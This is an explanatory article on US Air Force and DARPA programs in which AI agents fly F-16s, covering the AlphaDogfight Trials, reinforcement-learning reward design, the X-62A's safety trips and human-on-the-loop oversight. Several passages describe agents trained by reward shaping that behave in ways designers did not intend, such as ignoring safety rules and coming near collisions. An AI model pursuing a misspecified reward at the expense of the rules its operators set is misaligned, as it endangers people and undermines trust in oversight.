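# The US Air Force's AI-flown F-16s: the VENOM program and its July 2026 flights

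## What VENOM is and how an AI agent can fly a fighter

In July 2026 an AI agent flew a US Air Force F-16 fighter at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The agent is software that reads the aircraft's situation and chooses its control or tactical actions. A test pilot sat in the cockpit and could take back control at any moment.

The jet belongs to VENOM, short for Viper Experimentation and Next-gen Operations Model ("Viper" is the pilots' nickname for the F-16). VENOM is a joint program of the Air Force and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research. The program has modified six F-16s so that AI agents can fly them. Each has a VENOM Autonomy Kit, the added hardware and software that connect an agent to the jet's controls and sensors. Because the kit does not choose maneuvers, engineers can test different agents on the same aircraft. According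 to DARPA (2026), the pilot changes between human and AI control "with the flip of a switch".

### Who runs the program

DARPA started VENOM under Air Combat Evolution (ACE), its program of simulated and live AI dogfights, and ACE contractors designed the kit. A later DARPA program, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), now uses the jets to develop agents for combat at longer distances.

Two Air Force wings at Eglin share the test flying. The 96th Test Wing, through its 40th Flight Test Squadron, does developmental testing, which checks whether the modified aircraft works as designed and is safe to fly. The 53rd Wing, through its 85th Test and Evaluation Squadron, does operational testing, which checks whether a working system is useful to combat crews. At Eglin the two kinds of testing run side by side. Brewer and King, in *F-16s arrive to be modified for autonomous testing*, quote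 the head of VENOM's operational testing as saying that developmental and operational test pilots fly from the same base and can work together daily. The 40th Flight Test Squadron flew most of the early tests, according to King (2026), in *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests*.

Terry Wilson, of the Air Force Research Laboratory's Autonomy Capability Team, is the deputy program manager for both VENOM and AIR. Wilson's post matters more than the title suggests because AIR's leadership at DARPA was changing just as the flights began. Brig. Gen. James Valpiani, the program's manager, was due to leave at the end of July 2026, and Lt. Col. Patrick Highland was taking over.

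### How an agent differs from an autopilot

For decades, ordinary autopilots have held the heading, altitude or speed that a pilot sets, following rules that engineers wrote in advance. If the jet sinks below the set altitude, for example, the autopilot raises the nose by an amount that depends on how far it has sunk. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes the autopilots and terrain-avoidance systems then in service as deterministic and rule-based, and attributes this to a general lack of trust in AI-based control.

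Researchers have been trying to write such rules for air combat since the 1950s. The rules are hard to write in advance because the right move depends on what two fast aircraft are doing at once and on what the opponent does next. To build a learning agent, engineers instead decide what the agent can sense, which controls it can move and what counts as doing well, and a learning algorithm then searches for a rule that does well. One drawback is that nobody can simply read the resulting rule, because it is stored in a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers that turns inputs into outputs.

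DARPA has not said who built the agents that fly on VENOM, and it declined to name the contractors when Aerospace America asked. The agent that Pope and colleagues built at Lockheed Martin is a useful documented example of this kind of software, though the agents at Eglin may work differently. It competed in the AlphaDogfight Trials, DARPA's contest of simulated F-16 dogfights, and its designers published its inputs, outputs and most of its formulas.

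This software differs from the language models behind chatbots, which learn mainly by predicting text and take in and produce text. The Lockheed Martin agent took in positions, speeds and angles and put out settings for the flight controls. An agent can fly a fighter without using language, and nobody on board types instructions to it. The two technologies do share some methods, including reinforcement learning, described below. Developers also use it to refine language models, and Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has a chapter on the subject.

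### Learning by trial, error and reward

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. Murphy describes it as a loop between an agent and its environment, here the jet, the air and the opponent. The agent receives an *observation*, the information it has about its situation, and responds with an *action*. The environment then changes, and the agent receives a new observation and a *reward*, a single number that scores how well it is doing. Training changes the *policy*, the rule that turns observations into actions.

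The aim is a policy that earns the highest total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less than early ones. In symbols, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that makes this quantity as large as possible:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots + \gamma^t r_t + \cdots \big], \quad 0 \le \gamma < 1.$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, sets how quickly future rewards lose weight. $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the expected value, meaning the average over all the ways an engagement might go when the agent follows policy $\pi$. According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a discount factor near 1 makes an agent give more weight to long-term rewards, while one near 0 makes it favor immediate rewards.

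This example of one step in the loop uses numbers from the formulas of Pope and colleagues. The agent is chasing an opponent that is 4,000 feet ahead and turning. The agent's jet is 20 degrees off the line of the opponent's tail, and its nose points 40 degrees away from the opponent. The observation lists the jet's own position, velocity, acceleration, attitude, fuel and thrust, and the opponent's position, velocity and attitude. The policy uses this observation to compute four settings: aileron (which rolls the jet), elevator (which pitches the nose up or down), rudder (which swings the nose sideways) and throttle. It might roll the jet toward the opponent and pull the nose around. The simulator then moves both aircraft forward by a fiftieth of a second and calculates the reward.

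One part of that reward depends on position. It is about 0.78 when the agent's nose points 40 degrees away from the opponent, 0.89 at 20 degrees, and approaches 1 when the agent is directly behind the opponent and pointing straight at it. Another part rewards closing in from behind. Closing at 100 feet per second adds about 0.18 from 4,000 feet away but only 0.01 from 1,500 feet, because the designers did not want the agent to rush past its target.

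A hard-turning fighter swings its nose by less than a degree in a fiftieth of a second, so a single reward hardly separates a good action from a bad one, but the total over the next few seconds does. Pope and colleagues set the discount factor at 0.99, so at 50 steps a second, a reward one second ahead keeps about 61 percent of its weight, a reward two seconds ahead 37 percent, and a reward ten seconds ahead less than 1 percent. The policies that moved the controls therefore had a short time horizon by a pilot's standards. A second layer of the agent chose among these policies only ten times a second, so the same discount factor reached about five times as far ahead.

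At first an agent does not know which actions earn rewards, so it has to try many. Over a very large number of steps, the algorithm adjusts the network to pick actions with a high expected total reward more often. The Lockheed Martin team also added a bonus for varying the actions, which stops an agent from settling too early on one approach that works. Training one of the policies that moved the controls took up to a month. Nobody could train an agent this way with real jets. According to *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026), flight data is scarce, expensive and often classified, and what an agent learns in simulation carries over better when the simulated aircraft, sensors and weapons are closer to the real ones.

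Designers influence an agent's behavior most through their choice of reward. The contest's own scoring gave points only for damage, which an agent inflicted by holding its opponent inside a narrow cone ahead of its nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away. A beginner moving at random might never get its opponent into that cone, and so might never learn anything. Pope and colleagues therefore added the smaller rewards for position and closing speed, a practice called reward shaping. Two of their policies received no reward for being behind the opponent and, as a result, learned to attack from every side, including head-on.

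A reward can also discourage a behavior without ruling it out. The designers subtracted points for flying too low, yet an early version of the agent still lost five of 100 test engagements against one opponent by dropping below the 1,000-foot floor. The version they entered in the final lost none of 300 that way. That improvement came from training and selection, and the reward still did not make flying too low impossible.

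An agent learning to fight also needs an opponent. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play as training an agent against copies or past versions of itself. The opponent then improves along with the learner, and no one has to script it. In a common form of the method, one side's policy stays fixed while the other adapts to it, and then the two swap roles. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the method's known weakness, which is that an agent can become expert at beating one particular opponent and forget how to beat earlier ones. To guard against this, Pope and colleagues varied their agent's opponents. It started against easy scripted ones, and once it was winning often enough, they added its own earlier versions and imitations of rival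 teams' agents. They used thirty opponents besides self-play and scheduled the difficult ones more often.

### Within and beyond visual range

Pilots divide air combat by distance. Within visual range, they dogfight, turning and maneuvering for position in a fight that may end with guns. Beyond visual range, the two sides know of each other only through sensors and data links, and they fight with missiles. ACE began with dogfights because pilots must master those basic maneuvers before harder missions, as Pope and colleagues explain. According to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, AI systems were routinely flying mock dogfights by September 2026, and combat beyond visual range was the next step.

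Fighting at long range changes the learning problem as well as the weapons. The simulator in the AlphaDogfight Trials gave each agent its opponent's exact position and speed, with no sensor error. A radar track of a distant aircraft may be late, wrong or the result of deception. In Murphy's terms, the observation no longer reveals the true state of the environment, so the agent has to act on an estimate. DARPA's *AIR* page lists uncertain knowledge, deception and larger engagements among the problems that earlier research had avoided.

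Larger engagements complicate the reward too. A pilot may do best by giving up a shot so that a wingman can take a better one. Yet *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* notes that work on larger formations still rewards each agent separately, so an agent's reward doesn't depend on what happens to its ally.

### Degrees of human control

With a human *in* the loop, the task depends on a person's actions throughout. For example, in September 2024 a pilot flew the X-62A VISTA, a one-of-a-kind experimental jet derived from the F-16, while software called Guardrails kept it inside set limits. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that the pilot deliberately pushed against those limits and the system passed all 14 test points. In debates about weapons, the phrase usually has the narrower meaning that a person must approve an attack before the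 machine can carry it out.

With a human *on* the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. In VENOM, that person is the safety pilot, a test pilot on board who can take back control. Lt. Col. Joe Gagnon, who commanded the 85th Test and Evaluation Squadron when the first jets arrived, said the pilot can start and stop specific algorithms in real time. Brewer and King reported that Gagnon also ruled out any flight "without a human component".

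Full autonomy means a machine carries out a task with no person steering or supervising it. The agents in the AlphaDogfight Trials fought each other this way, though only in simulation. In each engagement, the agents chose their own maneuvers until one aircraft was out of the fight or 300 seconds had passed.

A pilot and an agent can each fly part of the same flight. On the first VENOM flight with an agent, the pilot took off by hand, gave control to the software and took it back to land, Aerospace America reported. When DARPA writes that the agent flew the jet "autonomously", it is referring to the middle of the flight, when a pilot was watching. The Air Force's planned Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the uncrewed jets for which DARPA is developing such agents, will have no one on board to watch the agent.

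## Simulated dogfights, 2019 to 2020

DARPA announced its Air Combat Evolution program in May 2019. By then, AI had beaten the best human players at chess, Go and the video game StarCraft II, but no AI could outfight a person in a fighter jet. DARPA's *Training AI to Win a Dogfight* (2019) describes a plan for software to take over split-second maneuvering at close range so that the pilot could direct a group of cheaper uncrewed aircraft from the cockpit.

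Pilots will hand over the maneuvering only if they trust the software, so DARPA made trust the stated goal of ACE. It expected dogfights to be rare in future wars, but chose them because the Air Force uses dogfight training to test how far it can rely on a new pilot. Dan Javorsek, the Air Force officer and former F-16 pilot who managed ACE, wanted AI agents to start with the same test. He complained in Popular Science's *Watch a computer clobber a human pilot* that other projects had concentrated on combat beyond visual range, "which is not the first thing we do with our pilots".

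The dogfight also suited the technology because it has a clear objective and a measurable result, and the aircraft's physical limits restrict what either side can do. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) add in *AlphaDogfight Trials* that a simulated dogfight runs much faster than real time, so an agent can practice it many times. These are reasons to expect quick progress, but they also make the dogfight an easier problem for software than most of what a fighter pilot does.

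ACE was to move from simulation to small uncrewed aircraft and then to full-size jets. Before awarding the main contracts, DARPA held a smaller contest, the AlphaDogfight Trials, to find out whether an agent could learn to dogfight and to attract companies that did not usually work for the Pentagon. The trials were related to ACE but not formally part of it, according to DARPA (2019), and they offered no prize money. Javorsek called the final fight against a human pilot the "grand prize".

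### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA selected eight teams: Aurora Flight Sciences (a Boeing company), EpiSci, the Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech. The smallest team had four people. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulator, supplied practice opponents and ran the events.

The simulator used JSBSim, an open-source program that calculates how an aircraft moves in response to its controls. Teams flew a simulated F-15 in the first trial and an F-16 from the second trial on, as Trevithick (2020), in *AI Claims "Flawless Victory" Going Undefeated In Digital Dogfight*, reported. Every fight was one against one, with guns and no missiles. The simulator did not model bullets. The damage to an opponent inside the firing cone depended on the distance $d$ in feet:

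$$\text{damage per second} = \frac{3000 - d}{2500}, \quad 500 \le d \le 3000.$$

Each aircraft started with a health of 1, so an opponent inside the cone would lose all its health in one second at 500 feet and in five seconds at 2,500 feet.

APL's simplest practice opponent flew straight and level at a fixed speed, like a cruise missile. A more capable one followed a script. If it detected an attacker closing from behind, for example, it could slow sharply so that the attacker overshot. The most advanced had learned by self-play. APL gave the teams these opponents to train against before the first trial, in November 2019.

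Javorsek told Popular Science that many agents in that trial flew into the ground and that others seemed to stop tracking the opponent and flew off in some direction. By the second trial, in January 2020, the leading agents were flying maneuvers that resembled the basic ones pilots learn. The pandemic then delayed the final from March to August, and APL added an online round in May in which the teams' agents fought one another for the first time.

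APL streamed the final event from its laboratory in Maryland on August 18–20, 2020. The agents fought APL's opponents on the first day and one another on the second. The best four advanced to a knockout round on the third day, with 20 fights in each match. In the semifinals, Lockheed Martin beat PhysicsAI by 13 kills to 2, and Heron Systems beat Aurora 17 to 2. Heron, a company of about 30 people, then beat Lockheed Martin 16 to 4 in the final.

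DeMay and colleagues attribute Heron's success to aggressive and very accurate head-on gun attacks. Heron trained its agent by reinforcement learning alone. The agent adjusted its controls about ten times a second, while most rivals seemed to do so about fifty times. Benjamin Bell, an engineer at Heron, argued in Aviation Today (2020) that the slower rate helped because it made the flying smoother and forced the agent to line up attacks that would still be good over the next few seconds.

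### The match against a human pilot

Heron's agent then fought an F-16 pilot from the District of Columbia Air National Guard, whom DARPA identified only by the call sign Banger. According to Air Force Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*, Banger had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had recently graduated from the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course. Banger wore a virtual-reality headset and flew from a mock cockpit. They fought five times, from starting positions that gave neither side an advantage.

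The agent won all five fights. In the early ones it scored quick kills as the two aircraft first met. "Standard things we do as fighter pilots are not working," Banger said between rounds (Pressman, 2020, *An F-16 pilot took on A.I. in a dogfight. Here's who won*). Banger lasted longer each time. In the fifth fight, Banger escaped the opening head-on attacks with abrupt climbing and diving turns and drew the agent into a long turning fight, but still lost. A Navy squadron commander counted 15 valid gun attacks by the agent over the five fights and none by Banger (The War Zone, *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander's Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*).

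Agents other than Heron's also won. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air-to-Air Combat* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021), the conference version of the Lockheed Martin paper, describes the company's agent as one of four that beat a Weapons Instructor Course graduate 5–0. So the result did not depend on one company's method, although all the agents had the same advantages from the simulator.

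### How the Lockheed Martin agent worked

Lockheed Martin named its hierarchical agent PHANG-MAN. Its three low-level policies could each fly a whole fight, and a fourth policy, the selector, switched among them.

The low-level policies received the simulator's raw readings and quantities the team calculated from them, such as the distance to the opponent, its direction as seen from the cockpit and the angle between the agent's nose and the opponent. They also received the change in many of these values over the previous fifth of a second, so the network could detect whether the opponent was drifting out of its sights. The team left out both aircraft's remaining health, which probably hurt the agent's performance in the final.

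The three policies had networks of the same size and received the same observations. They differed in their rewards and in the starting positions from which they trained:

- The *control zone* policy tried to get behind the opponent and stay there. Pilots use "control zone" for the region behind an aircraft from which it cannot shake off a pursuer, roughly a cone 20 degrees wide at 2,000 feet and 40 degrees wide at 4,000 feet. Fighter pilots advised on this policy's reward.
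- The *aggressive shooter* tried to aim at the opponent from any direction and earned more for hits at close range.
- The *conservative shooter* also attacked from any direction but earned about the same for a hit at any distance within range.

All three learned by an algorithm called soft actor-critic, which trains two kinds of network together. The *actor* is the policy itself. The *critic* estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward to expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. Leaving out the bonus for varied actions, the algorithm adjusts the critic so that

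$$Q(s_t, a_t) \approx r_t + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})\big].$$

The value of an action should match its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next. The actor then shifts toward actions to which the critic assigns high values. The agent can therefore learn from a short stretch of a fight before the outcome is known. The training system stored up to five million such experiences and replayed the most informative ones more often.

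Once the three policies were good enough, the team froze them and trained the selector. Every five steps, the selector took a shorter list of observations as input and chose which policy would fly the jet next. Its reward stayed close to the contest's scoring. Hitting the opponent or being hit changed the reward by up to about 5 points, pointing away from the opponent reduced it by at most 1, and flying too low also reduced it. The selector could therefore use the control zone policy to gain position and switch to a shooter when a hit was likely. In tests, it did at least as well as the best single policy against each opponent, and much better against many.

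### How a change in reward changes behavior

A small calculation with the formulas of Pope and colleagues shows why the control zone policy and the shooters learned to fight so differently. Let $\theta$ be the angle in degrees between the agent's nose and the opponent. The control zone policy's reward for position is close to

$$1 - \frac{\theta}{180}$$

when the agent is well behind the opponent's wings, and close to −1 when it is well in front of them, wherever its nose points. The shooters have a different term in its place:

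$$-\left(\frac{\theta}{180}\right)^{4/9}.$$

This term depends only on aim, and it is the same in front of the opponent as behind.

The agent might end up meeting the opponent head-on with its nose exactly on target, or directly behind the opponent with its nose still 60 degrees off.

| Position | Control zone reward | Shooter reward |
|---|---:|---:|
| Head-on, aimed exactly | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| Directly behind, nose 60° off | +0.67 | −0.61 |

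The control zone policy receives more reward behind the opponent than head-on, even with nothing in its sights, while the two shooters receive more head-on. Over millions of steps, training therefore pushes the control zone policy toward the opponent's tail and the shooters toward a frontal attack, although nobody programmed either maneuver. The table leaves out the rewards for hitting and the penalties for being hit, which roughly cancel when two aircraft within range aim at each other.

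The difference between the two shooters is smaller. For each step with the opponent in its sights, the aggressive shooter earns about 2.4 points at 2,500 feet and 3.7 at 1,200 feet, so it gains by closing in. The conservative shooter earns about the same at both distances, 3.0 and 2.9 points. Consistent with these rewards, Pope and colleagues observed that the aggressive policy took damaging shots that left it open to a counterattack, while the conservative one held a good firing position even when its hits did little damage.

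Designers can also change an agent's behavior by accident. Early in training, fights often ended almost as soon as one aircraft scored a hit, so the agents had few examples of shooting to learn from. The team therefore gave both aircraft ten times their normal health. In the final against Heron, the agent tended to break off its head-on attacks inside 800 feet to prepare for the next pass, while Heron's agent kept firing. With ten times the health, both aircraft would usually have survived to make another pass, but in the contest the fight often ended before then.

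Under the contest's damage formula, breaking off a head-on pass early reduces the damage done to the opponent. Two aircraft flying straight at each other at 500 miles per hour each close at about 1,467 feet per second and cross the whole firing range, from 3,000 to 500 feet, in 1.7 seconds. Perfect aim throughout takes away 85 percent of the opponent's health. Breaking off at 800 feet reduces that to 66 percent, because the last 300 feet are the most damaging. In the final, PHANG-MAN scored 7 percent more shots than Heron's agent, but from farther away on average, and Heron's agent often won with only a little health left.

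Pope and colleagues suspect that the extra health caused this habit, and that leaving out the opponent's health made it worse, because the agent could not tell when one more hit would win. They do not report retraining the agent to test this, but the explanation fits both the arithmetic and the way the agent lost.

Developers disagreed about whether to use detailed rewards at all. DeMay and colleagues warn that such rewards often encourage behavior the designers did not intend and can keep an agent from finding the best strategy. APL preferred to start its own agents on easier versions of the task and gradually increase the difficulty. Lockheed Martin's tests give some support to detailed rewards. A selector rewarded only for hits and penalized only for being hit finished 91 wins ahead over 300 fights. Two later selectors that used the same three policies but were also penalized for poor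 aim and low flying finished 119 and 126 ahead. But the team also changed the starting positions, so the rewards may not explain the whole difference.

The version that Lockheed Martin entered had the best record in those tests, with 191 wins, 57 losses and 52 draws. The first version had won only 52 more fights than it lost. All three opponents were the team's own earlier agents or policies, chosen because they resembled rivals' agents. The scores are therefore a better measure of the team's progress than of how its agent would do against an unfamiliar one like Heron's.

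The team also found that the same agent could win a fight on one type of graphics processor and lose it on another. The processors' outputs differed by about one part in a million, probably through rounding, but at 50 decisions a second the differences grew until the aircraft flew different paths. The team fixed this by cutting the inputs to six decimal places and the control settings to two. The finding is a reason to retest an agent before flying it on a different computer.

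### What the simulation left out

DeMay and colleagues list the agents' exact knowledge of the opponent, which they call "perfect state information", among the contest's unrealistic features. They tried to give the human pilot comparable help by adding gauges for the opponent's distance and closing speed, and an icon that pointed toward the other aircraft when it was out of view. But the pilot had to look at and interpret these displays during the fight, while the agent received every value directly at each step.

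Aiming was easier than aiming a real gun. Bullets take time to arrive, so a pilot has to judge the range and aim ahead of a moving target. In the simulator, an agent only had to point its aircraft's nose at the opponent, and Pressman compares the weapon to a laser beam.

The agents also ignored safety rules that human pilots follow in training. An F-16 pilot must stay at least 500 feet from the other aircraft and may fire the gun only from certain angles. The Navy commander explains that training rules forbid head-on gun attacks because the two aircraft may collide. *Round One* (Center for Public Integrity, 2020) reports that Heron's agent sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision. In a real fight, a pilot who destroys a target at very close range may also fly through the debris, a risk that the simulator's scoring did not penalize.

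These rules put Banger at a disadvantage. The pilot began the match by following them, Air Force Magazine reported, and had years of habits built on them. Pilots cannot practice the agent's best attack against each other, so few would think to use it or know how to counter it.

The simulation gave Banger, the human pilot, one artificial advantage because he sat in a chair and felt no acceleration, even in a prolonged turn at 9 g, which pushes a pilot down with nine times normal weight. After enduring 9 g for about 30 seconds in a centrifuge, the Navy commander went home and took a nap. The agent's simulated F-16 had the limits of a real one, so the agent gained no advantage by exceeding them.

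The fifth fight is the best evidence that the forbidden attacks do not explain the whole result, because Banger survived them and still lost. The commander was also impressed by how efficiently the agent managed its speed and altitude in the turns. But this was only one fight, and the agent still had perfect information.

### What the organizers said the trials were for

Javorsek said at the time that the result came with "plenty of caveats and disclaimers", and that pilots never trust simulation alone. In DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), Javorsek said the goal was to earn the respect of a fighter pilot, and eventually of fighter pilots generally, by showing that an agent could quickly learn the basic maneuvers and use them in a simulated fight. Javorsek told Air Force Magazine that convincing even a couple of pilots would count as a success,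 and that a perfect system would still need about ten years to reach a combat jet such as the F-16.

The trials met that modest standard, but some of DARPA's other claims went further than the evidence. David Honey, the agency's acting deputy director, opened the final by declaring the tools ready for weapons designers to use. Javorsek's March 2021 slide presentation, *Air Combat Simulation and Training*, listed as "not debatable" that pilots without AI assistance will lose to an opponent who has it. The trials could not show this, because no pilot in them flew with an AI's help. The 5–0 score also did not measure how much pilots trusted the agents, which DARPA left for ACE to measure on real aircraft.

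In November 2020 DARPA awarded ACE contracts to Boeing, EpiSci, the Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems and PhysicsAI, according to DARPA (2020). Lockheed Martin, the runner-up, did not receive one. The five contractors were to extend the dogfights to two aircraft against one and two against two, first in simulation, then on small uncrewed aircraft and later on full-size jets. The X-62A was the first F-16-type aircraft that ACE's agents flew.

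## AI agents on the experimental X-62A, 2021 to 2023

The X-62A VISTA (Variable In-flight Simulator Test Aircraft) is a single two-seat F-16D that Lockheed and the research company Calspan rebuilt in the early 1990s to imitate other aircraft in flight. *VISTA NF-16D Programmable Display System Development* (Bailey and Landers, 1998) compares it to a ground simulator with real motion and a real view. By 1998 it had already reproduced the handling of the F-22 and India's Light Combat Aircraft. The Air Force Test Pilot School, at Edwards Air Force Base in California, also teaches with it. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that almost a thousand students and staff had used it to practice testing aircraft with "dangerously poor flying qualities" (Casem, 2021, *NF-16D VISTA becomes X-62A*).

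A jet that lets students fly bad designs safely is also suitable for testing untested AI, because in both cases software of unknown quality moves the controls and a separate system has to keep the aircraft safe.

In June 2021, partway through an upgrade, the Air Force designated the jet the X-62A. Engineers replaced its simulation system and added the System for Autonomous Control of the Simulation (SACS), which lets other software fly the aircraft. According to *Outgoing director of research at TPS shapes legacy via X-62A VISTA* (Hatch, 2023), the Test Pilot School had planned a simple update. Its research director, Christopher Cotting, led the team that instead made the jet a testbed for autonomous flight, with a new computer to run AI agents.

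### From an agent's command to the control surfaces

Even an ordinary F-16 depends on a computer to stay under control. Its designers gave up some natural stability to make it more maneuverable, so after a disturbance it returns to steady flight only if the flight control system corrects it. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025), written by an Air Force test pilot, describes the pilot's stick movement as a "request" to that system.

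The X-62A has a second flight control system alongside the F-16's own. In the original version, which Bailey and Landers describe, the crew engages the second system once the jet is in the air. It then commands the horizontal stabilizers, ailerons, rudder, flaps and engine thrust with almost full authority. The pilot in the front seat flies through this system, and the jet feels like the aircraft it is imitating. The safety pilot sits in the back.

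When an AI agent flies, its commands replace those of the pilot in the front seat. ACE's agents controlled the stick, rudder and throttle, according to Search, who adds that an agent moving the control surfaces directly would be unlikely to succeed. To turn harder, an agent therefore commands more stick, and the other computers calculate how the tail and wing surfaces must move.

The request first passes through the ACE Distributed Operations Manager (ADOM), software that connects every team's agents to the aircraft. Johns Hopkins APL wrote ADOM and also built simulated weapons, training rules and safety protocols for the tests. Lockheed Martin's SACS then converts the outside software's commands for the jet and sends information about the aircraft's state back to that software.

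The best published account of that conversion is in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, which covers the later Guardrails flights. In those flights, the software commanded a roll rate and a load factor, the number of g's the jet pulls. SACS converted the load factor into a pitch rate and left the roll rate unchanged. Lower layers of the system then calculated how far to deflect the elevator, ailerons and rudder. An ACE agent's commands may have started in a slightly different form, but they needed the same kind of conversion.

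For the ACE flights, the X-62A's simulation system made it handle like an F-16, which let engineers match its responses to those of the aircraft in the agents' training simulator.

### How the jet disconnects an agent

The X-62A's main protection is a set of automatic "safety trips". They monitor more than 200 limits, The Air Current reports. When the jet approaches a limit, a trip disengages the experimental controller, stabilizes the aircraft and hands control to the safety pilot. Gray, who was a safety pilot for ACE, said that for a moment "things still look like they're going bad", and then they slowly improve.

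The limits leave room for that recovery. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues explain in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (2022) that the simulation system confines experiments to a smaller range of flight conditions than an F-16 can safely reach. After a trip, the pilot has a jet with normal F-16 handling and some margin before the real limits. Hobbs and colleagues classify the trips as a form of run-time assurance, in which a separate, simpler safety system monitors a controller and overrides it near a limit.

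Engineers had proved the trips in the late 1990s and deliberately left them unchanged during the upgrade. Because the trips had already caught bad control software for two decades, engineers could trust them without understanding a neural network. Verifying an autonomous controller by traditional methods was impractical for a research program. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that it could require hundreds of billions of hours of testing. Gray told The Air Current that, with the trips in place, the school rated every AI test "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

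That rating applies to the whole arrangement of jet, trips and pilots, so a test could be low risk even if the agent flew badly. The arrangement also explains an apparent contradiction in the published descriptions. Calspan's *VISTA In-Flight Simulator* (2005), a data sheet for the older system, states that the simulation system is not critical to flight safety, so engineers can change its software quickly without extensive checks. The Air Force, however, described ACE's software changes as "flight-critical". The software moved the control surfaces, but a failure in it would not necessarily endanger the jet.

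The trips protect less against collisions with other aircraft, because a flight envelope describes the jet's own condition, such as its speed and load. In a 2015 formation-flying test on the same jet, the safety pilot was the primary protection against a collision, according to Hobbs and colleagues. The jet's automatic collision-avoidance system only recorded when it would have acted. ACE would face the same problem as soon as its flights included a second aircraft.

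### The first AI flights, December 2022

With the X-62A available, ACE skipped its planned flights on small uncrewed aircraft and went straight from simulation to a full-size jet. Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, who by then managed ACE, said in DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) that this saved a year or more.

The flights took place between December 1 and 16, 2022. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) counts 12 flight tests by two programs that shared the jet. ACE's agents practiced dogfighting, while agents from AFRL's own program, Autonomous Air Combat Operations, fought one-on-one beyond visual range. Both programs used simulated opponents and weapons, but the agents flew a real jet and had to stay within real airspace boundaries.

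Four teams supplied ACE's agents: EpiSci, PhysicsAI, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and Shield AI, which had bought Heron Systems in 2021. The teams tried their agents from various starting positions, with several test points on each flight. Engineers could switch between the two programs' software in minutes, and on some days both programs finished a test within hours of each other.

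Hefron reported no major problems but noted "some differences compared to simulation-based results". Col. James Valpiani, then the school's commandant, said the December flights were the first in which machine-learning agents controlled a fighter's flight path.

A team from the Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology joined ACE in 2022 with a different type of neural network, called a liquid time-constant network. According to Search, the team had an agent ready to fly within six months, while training for ACE could otherwise take years.

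ACE also tried to measure pilots' trust in AI agents. At the University of Iowa, test pilots flew in L-29 jet trainers and managed the wider battle while an agent handled the dogfight. Cockpit sensors recorded the pilots' physical responses, which DARPA hoped would give clues to whether they trusted the agent. The school held another trust test in simulators in January 2023.

### Dogfights against a crewed F-16, September 2023

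In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. The Air Force and DARPA did not disclose this until April 2024, when they announced the first dogfights between an AI agent and a person in real aircraft. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) gives official totals of 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. The flights ran from December 2022 to September 2023. The 12 tests in December included AFRL's own agents, so they may not all be among ACE's 21.

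The 100,000 lines of code the engineers changed are a poor measure of how much the agents improved. A single correction can affect thousands of lines, and an important change to a neural network may affect none, because the network's behavior depends on stored numbers.

The crews approached the dogfights in steps. The agent flew defensively first, then offensively, and finally in "high-aspect" engagements, in which the two jets meet nose to nose. Lt. Col. Maryann Karlen, the school's deputy commandant, said in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) that the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. That is probably their closing speed, since two jets meeting head-on at 600 miles per hour each would produce it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* gives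 a speed somewhat higher than Karlen's figure, Mach 2, or twice the speed of sound.

Two jets 2,000 feet apart and closing at 1,200 miles per hour would meet in about 1.1 seconds if neither turned. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* lists a minimum separation of 1,000 feet and a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet among the conditions for breaking off a fight. From 2,000 feet, the jets could have reached the separation limit in a little over half a second. That leaves a safety pilot hardly any time to notice and correct a mistake, so at that range the pilots depended heavily on the agent to follow the rules.

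In simulation, AI agents had consistently beaten human pilots, Hefron said, but those simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe. The teams added one before the live flights. They also trained and tested the agents to stay within the jet's flight limits, avoid collisions and follow the rules that human pilots follow in combat training. The agents had to respect weapons engagement zones and keep a clear line of fire. These requirements addressed one of the main objections to the 2020 contest, the winning agent's head-on gun attacks.

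In Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024), Valpiani defined trust in ACE by whether an agent achieved the aims of a dogfight while complying with established norms. The agents had sometimes behaved in ways the testers did not expect.

Two pilots were on board the X-62A, and either could disconnect the agent. According to Kohler, they never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights, and Hefron said the same of the flights leading up to them.

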